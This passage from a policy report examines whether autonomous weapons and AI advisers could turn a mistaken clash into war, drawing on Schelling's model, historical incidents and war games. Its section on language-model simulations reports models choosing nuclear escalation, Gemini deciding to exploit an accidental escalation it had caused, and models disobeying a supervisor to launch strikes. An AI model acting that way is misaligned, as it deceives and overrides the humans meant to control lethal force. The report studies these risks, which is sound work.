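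Schelling took seriously the danger that a frightened leader might start a war as insurance, believing that the enemy was about to start a worse one. But this makes sense only if striking first brings a large advantage. If waiting an hour does no harm, a leader can use the hour to find out what happened.

### The householder and the burglar

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may guess that the burglar thinks so. Either could then fire first in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

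Such fears look as if they should feed on each other until someone shoots. Schelling built a model to test this and found that they need not. Suppose each side values peace at 1 and a war in which both attack at once at 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Let *P* be the chance that the other side will attack for reasons of its own, such as bad judgement or a malfunction. In slightly simplified form, a side that waits can expect

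(1 − *P*) − *P* × *h*,

and a side that attacks can expect (1 − *P*) × *h*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk of attack, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait. Each can see that the other has no reason to strike, so knowing that the other is also afraid gives neither a reason to attack. At a 60 per cent risk, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so the frightened side should strike. Its opponent can make the same calculation, so both attack.

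A clash that raises the perceived risk from 20 to 49 per cent changes neither side's choice, but one that raises it to 51 per cent starts a war. Two rivals could therefore survive many clashes without learning how close they had come to war.

Schelling found that warning systems can make fear grow step by step. Such a system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. A more frightened government demands less evidence before it responds, so it misses fewer attacks but is more likely to attack in response to a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear, so it demands less evidence too.

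The process settles down only if the product of the two responses is less than one, as with two algorithms that react to each other's moves. Cold War officers adjusted their standard of evidence through orders and training, but a commander of armed drones could do it by changing one software setting.

### The case that wars are not accidental

Wars seem to have started by accident very rarely. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth to the twentieth century and found it hard to name one that was accidental. As Pottinger and Turpin (2024) summarise his explanation in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, leaders go to war because they are optimistic that fighting will bring them something they cannot get through peace. They often do not intend the length of the war, the number of dead or their own defeat.

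Pottinger and Turpin, two former White House officials, doubt that an accident would by itself start a war between the United States and China. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. People died both times, but Pottinger and Turpin see no serious possibility that either incident could have led to war. If a war did follow such an accident, they argue, it would be because Beijing had decided that the time was right and wanted an excuse. They also warn that fear of accidental war can make Washington so cautious that it weakens deterrence.

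Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, looked for pre-emptive wars, in which one side attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), he found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher best estimate, 29 per cent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars. But that estimate includes preventive wars, which governments start because they expect to be weaker later. A government that fears decline over ten years has plenty of time to check its facts, so the estimate is weak evidence about wars that begin in haste.

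In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the introduction to his book *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that such wars are rare partly because governments almost always keep the power to back down, since being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging. Schelling had suggested that governments could make threats believable by giving up that power. The alliance treaties that governments have signed since 1945 leave members room to stay out of a fight. Governments also do not let computers start wars, and Reiter writes that even the Soviet Perimeter system did not allow this.

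Reiter finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, though a chapter of *Untied Hands* allows for a small number of cases. He uses the term for any slide into war outside leaders' control, which includes what this report calls accidental war. In a summary for his publisher, also called *Untied Hands* (2025), he points to that year's fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, in which Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defences and left American warships alone. The larger war of 2026 does not contradict his finding, since the United States and Israel began it by choice.

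Blainey's definition is the weakest part of this case. If a president orders an attack because a computer wrongly shows incoming missiles, the order is deliberate, but the president would not have given it without the error. Altmann and Sauer fear this kind of decision. Blainey's history still counts against them, because such decisions also seem to be rare.

It can also be hard to tell whether a false report caused a war or was only a pretext for it. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. Their crews soon realised that there was no evidence of one, according to The Nation's *The Most Dangerous Game*, but President Lyndon Johnson's administration used the report to justify a much larger war in Vietnam. If the administration already wanted that war, the report was a pretext, but it still provided an occasion to act that the administration might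 otherwise have had to wait for.

Reiter shows that leaders do not give up control to make a threat convincing, but his argument does not cover giving up control over individual shots to save time, which armed forces may do without asking whether it limits their leaders' choices. The leaders will still decide whether to go to war, but they may have to do so after their drones have started fighting.

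### July 1914

The First World War is the best-known example of leaders losing control of a war. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before the Russian army was ready, so German generals saw every day of Russian mobilisation as a day lost. On one reading, the railway timetables then left the politicians no choice.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thought the theory of inadvertent war relied far too heavily on this reading. As quoted in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, he wrote that the theory is rooted in "a specific interpretation of a single historical episode". He and others argue that the leaders of 1914 knew what mobilisation meant when they ordered it.

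An episode on 1 August gives some support to both views, because the German war plan made it very hard to redirect the army but did not prevent the Kaiser from halting it. Wilhelm II believed for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The Kaiser still ordered a halt to the advance into Luxembourg, and let it go ahead only when he learned he had misunderstood the British.

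Many leaders were also confident of a quick victory. Some German commanders expected to defeat France within four to six weeks, and most British ministers expected Germany to lose within months. *The Paradoxes of War*, the Sydney Institute's review of Blainey's book, gives his view that the leaders were fully aware of what they were doing, but thought the outcome depended on skill when it depended on chance.

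The evidence fits a position between the two. Rulers still made the decision, but timetables let generals tell them that a day's delay could lose the war. In Schelling's model, the German plan raised *h*, the value of moving first. 1914 is therefore good evidence that plans which reward haste can push leaders towards war, though poor evidence that a war can start without anyone deciding on it. The crisis began with a murder, and Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia on purpose, so 1914 is also not an example of a malfunction that escalated.

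### Clashes that did not become wars

On 29 September 2022 a British surveillance aircraft, an RC-135 with about 30 people on board, was flying over the Black Sea and listening to Russian communications. Two Russian fighters shadowed it. According to a leaked Pentagon document described by The Nation, one of the pilots misunderstood an order from the ground and fired a missile at the aircraft. The missile malfunctioned and missed.

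The person controlling the weapon misunderstood the order, and no algorithm was involved. The Nation writes that a hit would have obliged all of NATO to respond together, but the treaty lets each member decide what action it considers necessary, which is the kind of flexibility Reiter describes.

Three weeks later Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament that Russia had blamed a technical malfunction and that Britain did not consider the launch a deliberate escalation. This explanation allowed both governments to close the matter, whatever London privately believed. Britain resumed the flights with fighter escorts, which protect the crew but put more armed aircraft near each other.

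The missile missed by luck, so nobody found out how Britain would have responded to 30 deaths. Incidents in which the weapon hit are better evidence of restraint. CNAS (2024) cites the American decision not to retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes several more recent cases, including some deliberate attacks that could have escalated.

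| Incident | What followed | What helped to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1962: Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba | No American retaliation | Leaders wanted a settlement and had time to seek one |
| 1988: an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | Iran called it deliberate, but the two countries did not go to war | Iran was already worn down by its war with Iraq |
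| 2018: Israel shot down an Iranian drone and bombed the base it came from | Syria shot down an Israeli jet, and Israel struck near Damascus | Russia intervened |
| 2019: Iran shot down an American surveillance drone | President Donald Trump ordered air strikes, then cancelled them | Trump had time to reconsider, and no American had died |
| 2023: a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea | No American strike | The drone had no crew |

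The Forge argues that uncrewed aircraft encourage escalation because governments take risks with them that they would not take with a pilot. That plausibly explains why Iran sent a drone into Israel. But having no crew aboard also makes it easier to stop afterwards, because losing a drone justifies less killing than losing a crew. Trump called off the 2019 strikes less than an hour before they were due, partly because he thought them out of proportion.

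The 2018 case is the most worrying because each response crossed a threshold that the previous one had not, and the exchange ended only when an outside power intervened. If the two sides had been Russia and the United States, no stronger state could have intervened.

In all of these incidents the leaders had at least a few hours to decide, and none had lost forces they needed for their own defence. They could also be fairly sure that no further attack was minutes away. American officials also had time to call off the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026. A mistaken battle between swarms could take away all of these advantages at once. It might destroy a large part of the forces at the front before leaders heard of it, and leave both sides unsure whether a second wave was coming.

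### What a record of no war can prove

The sceptics' best evidence is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that this may reflect successful de-escalation rather than low risk. The paper models the risk as a product whose last factor is the share of dangerous situations that nobody manages to calm.

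The lack of a superpower war in past proxy conflicts cannot show whether few of them became dangerous or leaders calmed most of those that did. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proxy conflicts become dangerous and leaders calm 99 per cent of those. The risk of a superpower war is then 0.5 per cent per conflict. The risk is the same if only one conflict in a hundred becomes dangerous and leaders calm half of those. In either case, the chance of 50 conflicts passing without a superpower war is about 78 per cent.

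Suppose faster weapons lower leaders' success rate by nine percentage points. In the world where danger is frequent and leaders are skilful, the risk per conflict rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one superpower war in 50 conflicts rises from 22 to 92 per cent. In the world where danger is rare, that chance rises only to about 26 per cent.

Kempkey and colleagues believe that the Cold War was closer to the dangerous world. They cite 1,152 false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defend an ally. The commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41 per cent of those cases.

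The first figure is weaker than it looks because it matches NORAD's count of conferences on possible threats, extended by a year, and that count included real missile tests. The second shows that deterrence often failed, but a failure to protect an ally falls far short of a superpower war. The "zero" may be too low, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years.

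Kempkey and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that managing crises peacefully depended on lines of communication built up over decades, hours to decide, red lines both sides recognised, and some distance between the superpowers and the forces they supported. They expect AI to weaken some of these conditions, but concede that it could also improve crisis management and that the overall effect may be small.

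Their account is closer to Reiter's than it first appears. Reiter writes that the recent conflicts stayed limited because the warring sides did not want them to grow and had the means to prevent it. Fast weapons do not change what leaders want, but they may take away some of those means, especially the hours in which a leader can ask questions, call the other side and cancel an order.

### From conventional fighting to nuclear weapons

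A battle between drones would begin as a conventional one, but it could spread to nuclear forces through equipment they share with conventional forces. A radar may guide air defences and also watch for nuclear missiles, and one communications network may carry orders for both kinds of force. An attacker who destroys such a radar to protect its bombers also removes part of the enemy's warning of a nuclear strike, and the enemy has to guess which effect was intended.

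In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, MIT researchers Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp say it is unclear whether Washington would accept radar evidence alone if an attack blinded the American warning satellites. Radars detect missiles later than satellites do, so the president would have both less evidence and less time.

The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Miscalculation* applies the phrase "use them or lose them" to missiles in fixed silos, but conventional attacks can create the same pressure more slowly. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and loses five on the first day of a war, at that rate it would have none left after the fourth day, even if the drones that hit them had been searching for ordinary trucks.

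The United States has little reason to fear losing its missiles in this way. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on all 400 American silos, assuming that every Russian missile would work perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles. Even after the larger attack, the United States would still have had around 1,000 warheads on submarines.

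Montoya and Kemp estimate that a retaliation plan for the full force would aim about 300 missiles at Russia's nuclear bases and silos and 100 at everything else. After an all-out Russian attack those silos would be empty, so the 102 surviving missiles would be enough for the remaining targets. The United States would therefore lose almost nothing by waiting. A country with a few dozen missiles and no submarines at sea could not count on having enough left to retaliate if it waited.

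Launch on warning is dangerous in a conventional war because the war makes a false alarm believable. Both sides may be firing missiles every day, and sensors can detect a missile but not whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Montoya and Kemp point out that launching before the enemy's warheads land does not reduce the number that land. If the United States would retaliate for a real attack anyway, the policy adds launches only when the alarm is false.

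Each additional week of fighting is another chance for one of these routes to lead to escalation. Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, and on which nobody can be sure of the risk of slipping. Even a steady risk of 1 per cent a week comes to about 23 per cent over six months.

### When the step is plausible

The same mistake can be harmless in one place and very dangerous in another. Suppose a clash between two swarms raises each government's estimate of an imminent attack from 5 to 40 per cent. If it happens over the open sea, far from anything valuable, a first strike might be worth only 0.2 in Schelling's model. Striking first is then the better choice only if the estimate is above 80 per cent, so both governments do better to wait.

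If the clash happens beside air bases where a first blow could destroy most of the other side's aircraft on the ground, a first strike might be worth 0.8. The chance of an enemy attack above which striking first is better than waiting then falls to 20 per cent. Both governments would still have waited before the clash. But if each now puts that chance at 40 per cent, attacking is worth 0.48 and waiting 0.28, so a mistake could start a war that neither side would otherwise have chosen.

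The estimate of 40 per cent should fall once investigators find the glint of sunlight in the recordings, or once the other government explains what happened and holds its remaining forces back. The danger is greatest if that takes six hours but the chance to strike first will pass within one hour.

The crisis may not end at once even after both sides learn that the first shot was a mistake. Schelling noted that when both sides have gone on high alert, the one that relaxes first is exposed to attack. Each may therefore keep its forces ready for days, and another false alarm could come while both are still frightened.

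A first nuclear strike gains almost nothing against an enemy that can certainly retaliate, so *h* is close to zero, and even a leader who strongly suspects an attack has no good reason to launch. It is therefore more plausible that a mistaken clash would lead to a conventional war than directly to a nuclear one, except where a government doubts that its own weapons would survive a first strike.

Altmann and Sauer's fifth premise depends heavily on their scenario being set in a severe crisis. Outside such a crisis, the historical record gives good reason to expect leaders to contain a mistaken clash, even a deadly one.

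## What war games and simulated crises show

Opposing autonomous weapons have rarely met in a real crisis, so researchers have simulated such crises in war games, in which people or computer programs play the governments and commanders. A single game can cover Altmann and Sauer's whole argument, from the decision to give machines more freedom to the war that may follow.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

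*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by RAND, an American research organisation that studies defence policy, describes the war game closest to the 2017 argument. The players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. They chose how much these systems did on their own, and used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the machines led to escalation the players had not intended.

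The players' signalling resembles Horowitz's thought experiment about automatic weapons at the Cuban blockade, in which delegating to machines makes a threat more convincing. But the other side cannot see a software setting, so it may not notice the signal. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

One game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. There was no second game with the same crisis and slower machines, so other features of the scenario may also have contributed to the escalation. The lead author, Yuna Wong, had designed games about the dangers of trusting AI too much, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). A designer looking for a danger may build a game that leads players into it. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games.

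### When the aircraft has no crew

The RAND game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. But the lack of a crew may help keep a clash small, as it apparently did when Iran shot down an American drone in 2019.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether people respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane. Twenty-eight people with military experience, in seven teams, had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for four randomly chosen teams and a plane with four people on board for the other three. The scenario was otherwise the same.

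All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance of this exact split would have been 1 in 35. Six teams worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation, including two of the three that proposed strikes. The drone teams preferred measures such as protesting diplomatically, moving later flights away from the border, or escorting them with fighters.

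Lin-Greenberg also describes two real incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg also notes in a later book, described in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that governments are more willing to risk drones. That willingness could cancel out this restraint. If drones made shootdowns three times as common, the chance of each shootdown leading to strikes would have to fall by more than two-thirds for the total number of strikes to fall.

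The experiment is good evidence that people may accept the loss of one drone when they have half an hour to think. Lin-Greenberg expected this restraint to weaken if repeated losses seriously reduced a country's ability to fight, and losing a swarm in seconds could reduce it that much. And in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, the software would have fired back before any planning team met.

### Language models in simulated crises

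Many recent simulations use language models, the software behind chatbots, as players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented countries interacting over 14 days. In each game, one model ran all eight countries, and every day each country chose among 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each played ten games in each of three scenarios, 150 games in all.

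None of the models significantly reduced tensions, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Escalation sometimes rose unpredictably by more than half in a single day. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did in about one action in 500 in the scenario without an initial conflict. These models are now outdated.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options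 that involved a concession.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which a nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent than the player had chosen. Only that player was told it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament resulted from these accidents. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a step that was already extreme, once a final nuclear warning and once an expanded nuclear campaign.

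The models did not always try to correct an accident. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that its accidental escalation had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to keep the territory it had gained. If a government behaved this way, a mistake would be harder to undo, because its opponent would have no reason to believe its next explanation.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, and put each question to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of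 answers, depending on the model.

The two results look further apart than they are, because Payne counted games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. The two sides in Payne's study made about 31 choices per game in total. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. For that figure to reach 95 per cent, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the researchers set up the crises.

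### How prompts, goals and scoring shape the result

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that made a concession while its opponent attacked would usually lose territory. Some scenarios also included a warning to players that the opportunity might not come again.

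League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends more on goals than on anything built into the models. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

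That was a handful of runs, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell whether the free choice of goals or the free choice of moves made the difference to Payne's result. Others blame the models' training texts, which cover threats and deterrence much more than how crises end peacefully. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could separate the effects of goals and moves. But real governments give their armed forces goals, so a model that stays calm only without a goal would offer little reassurance.

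An average escalation score can also hide the most important result, which is how often a model launches nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues gave an action −2 points if it reduced tension, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike, so 15 acts of posturing counted as much as one nuclear strike. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, averaged 19.1, slightly better than GPT-3.5's 20.9. Yet about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

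Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can lower its escalation score considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions, and ran each version ten times.

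| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Tension still rose during the game, but the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if 50 words can make a model much calmer, a different instruction might make it more aggressive. The study also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so the instruction may have worked partly by making the model give in.

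A calm adviser can also encourage an opponent to attack. *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a 2024 game in which the team playing China faced two American national security councils, one made up of people and one run by AI. The AI council signalled a preference for minimising confrontation, and China attacked two Taiwanese island groups in preparation for an invasion. China backed down against the human council, which seemed more willing to fight. One game against each council is too little to establish a pattern, but the result shows why a lower escalation score does not necessarily mean a lower risk of war.

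It is less clear than some summaries suggest that models are more aggressive than people. In a fictional crisis between the United States and China, models and national security experts made many similar choices. Payne describes the models in that comparison as significantly more aggressive, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be more aggressive. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how often experts would have recommended nuclear threats in the same scenarios.

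### Advice and the time to refuse it

These simulations measure whether a language model chooses or recommends escalation, but the 2017 argument depends on whether a person has time to overrule the model. Even an aggressive model may do little harm if an officer can reject its advice, while one that usually gives sensible advice can start a war if its rare mistakes take effect immediately.

Suppose software wrongly proposes an attack in 2 per cent of alarms, and an officer with time to check rejects 95 per cent of those proposals. One alarm in 1,000 then leads to a wrongful attack. If the officer has no time to check, 20 in 1,000 do. Even if better instructions cut the wrong proposals by 57 per cent, about nine in 1,000 alarms would still lead to a wrongful attack without that check.

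In Rivera and colleagues' game, each turn represented a whole day, and no person could cancel an action however long it took. In Payne's games, a deadline set which turn was the last but didn't give GPT-5.2 less time to work out each move. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It escalated when it was about to lose for good, which is evidence about desperation rather than haste. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

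The study by Jensen and colleagues offers indirect evidence of what an officer loses when short of time. Models answered each question about escalation five times, and gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of the questions. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An officer with time to ask only once would see one answer and the reasons given for it, and would miss the instability that asking again would often reveal.

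Repeating the question is still a weak check, because it cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale.

Officers who approve one step at a time may also miss a gradual change. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with three models and scored the civilian harm implied by the models' choice of targets. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Each proposal may have looked only slightly worse than the one before, and an officer in a hurry is less likely to compare it with the first.

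Having time to refuse helps only if the software obeys the refusal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in simulations and found that the models could disobey a supervisor's commands and launch nuclear strikes. This danger is separate from the lack of time that concerned Altmann and Sauer.

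### A test of speed itself

Researchers could test the effect of speed by running the same crisis with and without an enforced delay. Lin-Greenberg's games show how to change one feature and keep the rest the same. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has also run crisis games as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, those games varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. A similar trial could vary how long players had to act.

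In such a test, one player might act as an officer guarding a group of armed drones near an enemy swarm. Software detects a possible launch and prepares to fire back. In half of the games it would fire at once, and in the other half it would first give the officer 60 seconds to cancel the shot. Another player, acting as head of government, would then decide whether to send in more forces.

Most alarms would be false, but some would have to be real, so that officers could not succeed by cancelling every shot. The number of drones lost to real attacks would measure the harm done by the delay. Without a delay, the software would fire at every false alarm by design, so the more informative results would be how many of these shots officers cancel when there is a delay, and how often the shots they don't cancel lead to war.

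Because extra time may be useless without separate evidence, as at Minab, the test needs four versions.

| | One sensor | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | The software fires on one reading | The software fires only if both sensors detect a launch |
| 60-second delay | The officer sees the same reading as the software | The officer can compare both readings |

If officers with two sensors made at least as many mistakes as software with two sensors, the second sensor would be preventing errors and the officer would add little. That would count against Altmann and Sauer's emphasis on human judgement, but not against the need for a double-check. If officers made fewer mistakes because they noticed, for instance, that the supposed attack made no political sense, that would support Altmann and Sauer.

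A language model can play the rival government, but people would have to play the officers. A 60-second delay in the model's instructions is only more text for it to process, and it does not panic or get tired as a person might.

The number of games needed to detect an effect of the delay depends on how often games end in war. If the delay cut that share from 50 to 20 per cent, about 40 games with the delay and 40 without would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it cut the share from 5 to 2 per cent, the same chance would require almost 600 games in each group. Lin-Greenberg ran seven games in total.

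Players also expect something to happen in a game, and League and Dawson warn that this makes them more inclined to act than they would be in reality. Long shifts with only one or two alarms would be closer to a real duty officer's work, though they would make each game expensive. Armed forces could run these games in training centres, away from live screens, so that test data does not reach those screens as it did in November 1979.

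## Ways to keep a check when time is short

Officers who dismissed Cold War false alarms had independent evidence, time to look at it and the authority to stop the response. From 1963, American and Soviet leaders also had a direct line to each other. Fast weapons can take away any of these, and a safeguard helps only if it restores what is missing. A rule that a person must approve every shot preserves human authority, but it does little if that person has half a second to decide and only one screen to check.

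### The American directive

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Supervised defences that protect bases and ships against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews.

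The review happens long before any crisis, so it cannot catch a particular false alarm. It can still help if the reviewers reject weapons that rely on one sensor or that nobody can switch off. Under another provision, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. That gives a person a second chance to decide, provided the radio link works.

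These rules may change soon. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but by late September the government had published no new version, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Xinhua. The directive is not a statute, so the board that Hegseth created in January to waive non-statutory requirements could apparently waive it. Changes to the definitions could also affect which weapons need the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions.

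### What a person adds without separate evidence

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who sees only the recommendations cannot tell which 50. Rejecting 5 per cent at random would leave about 48 wrong targets on the list and remove about as many correct ones. An officer with a separate source that exposes nine in ten of the wrong targets would leave only five. Critics of "human in the loop" rules therefore think that approval alone adds little, and the Minab strike and Holbrook's experiments support them.

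Human approval has some value even when the person has no separate evidence. It makes someone answerable for the decision, and, as Scharre argued, a person can stop the weapon after the first visible failure. But that is too late if the first shot starts a fight.

Armed forces can restore an independent check by requiring a second source before any shot, and software can apply that rule in a fraction of a second. If one check in a billion went wrong, the two swarms of 1,000 drones would produce about 12 false alarms a week. If a drone could fire only when another drone, watching from a different angle, detected the same launch, and one false detection in 1,000 fooled both, the rate would fall to one false alarm in about 83 weeks. The second source has to be independent of the first, and Maven's new re-review of intelligence is useful only if it meets the same condition.

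Commanders also have to decide in advance what happens when one sensor fails. If the swarm may open fire based on the remaining sensor alone, an enemy can remove the double-check by jamming the other. If it may not, the same jamming can leave the whole swarm unable to defend itself.

### Limits and pauses

Limits on area, duration and ammunition can end a mistake early and bring a person back into the decision, though they do not make any single decision more accurate. Suppose a swarm carries 800 missiles and may fire only ten before an officer has to release more. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for an attack, that side fires at most ten missiles before a person is involved. Similarly, a swarm whose permission to fire lapses every 30 minutes cannot start a fight on the previous day's orders.

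These limits are a handicap when the attack is real. So is a pause, because a commander can stop only their own side, whereas the exchange that halted trading in 2010 stopped both buyers and sellers. Lanchester's square law, a standard model of combat in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting, gives a rough idea of the disadvantage.

Suppose two swarms have 100 drones each, and each drone destroys one enemy drone every ten seconds on average. If both sides fire from the start, neither has an advantage. If one side spends five seconds checking first, it loses 50 drones before it fires a shot, and the other side wins with about 87 drones left (the square root of 100² − 50²). Because a five-second check can decide the fight, a commander will want to be very sure that the enemy is pausing too.

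A force can reduce the losses from a pause by holding back only some kinds of fire. Its software could dodge and shoot down incoming missiles at once, but wait for a person's approval before attacking the drones that launched them. If this cut the losses during the five-second pause from 50 drones to ten, the side that paused would begin with 90 drones against 100, a gap that a small reserve could close. If the alarm was false, the software would waste a few interceptors at worst, and the other side would have no attack to answer. This is probably the best safeguard a force can adopt alone at close range, although it depends on whether the drones can survive without shooting back.

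### Waiting out a nuclear warning

A nuclear power can gain time without anyone else's cooperation by not relying on launch on warning. With the figures that Barrett and colleagues used, about 40 per cent of false alarms about submarine missiles would still be unresolved when an American leader's decision time ran out. Ten more minutes would reduce that to about 2 per cent. If the leader can wait until the predicted moment of impact, the absence of an explosion will show that the alarm was false.

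The United States could wait and still retaliate because most of its submarines would survive an attack. The larger risk is that the first warheads would kill the leaders or cut their communications before they could order retaliation. Waiting therefore also requires communication links that survive and successors with clear authority. A country with a few dozen missiles in known places would need submarines or mobile launchers before it could safely wait, and its rivals might see those as preparations for war.

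In 2013 President Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, while keeping the ability to do so. An American president who waits is less likely to launch on a false alarm, even if Russia doesn't trust the policy. A rival cannot verify such a policy, because the missiles look the same with or without it.

### Hotlines

Altmann and Sauer mention the hotline among the Cold War safeguards. It lets leaders restore contact, but if they need five minutes to write, translate and read a message, they cannot stop two swarms that destroy each other in seconds. They can still affect whether anyone sends more forces afterwards. One government can explain that its software mistook sunlight for a launch, and the other can compare that explanation with its own recordings before deciding how to respond.

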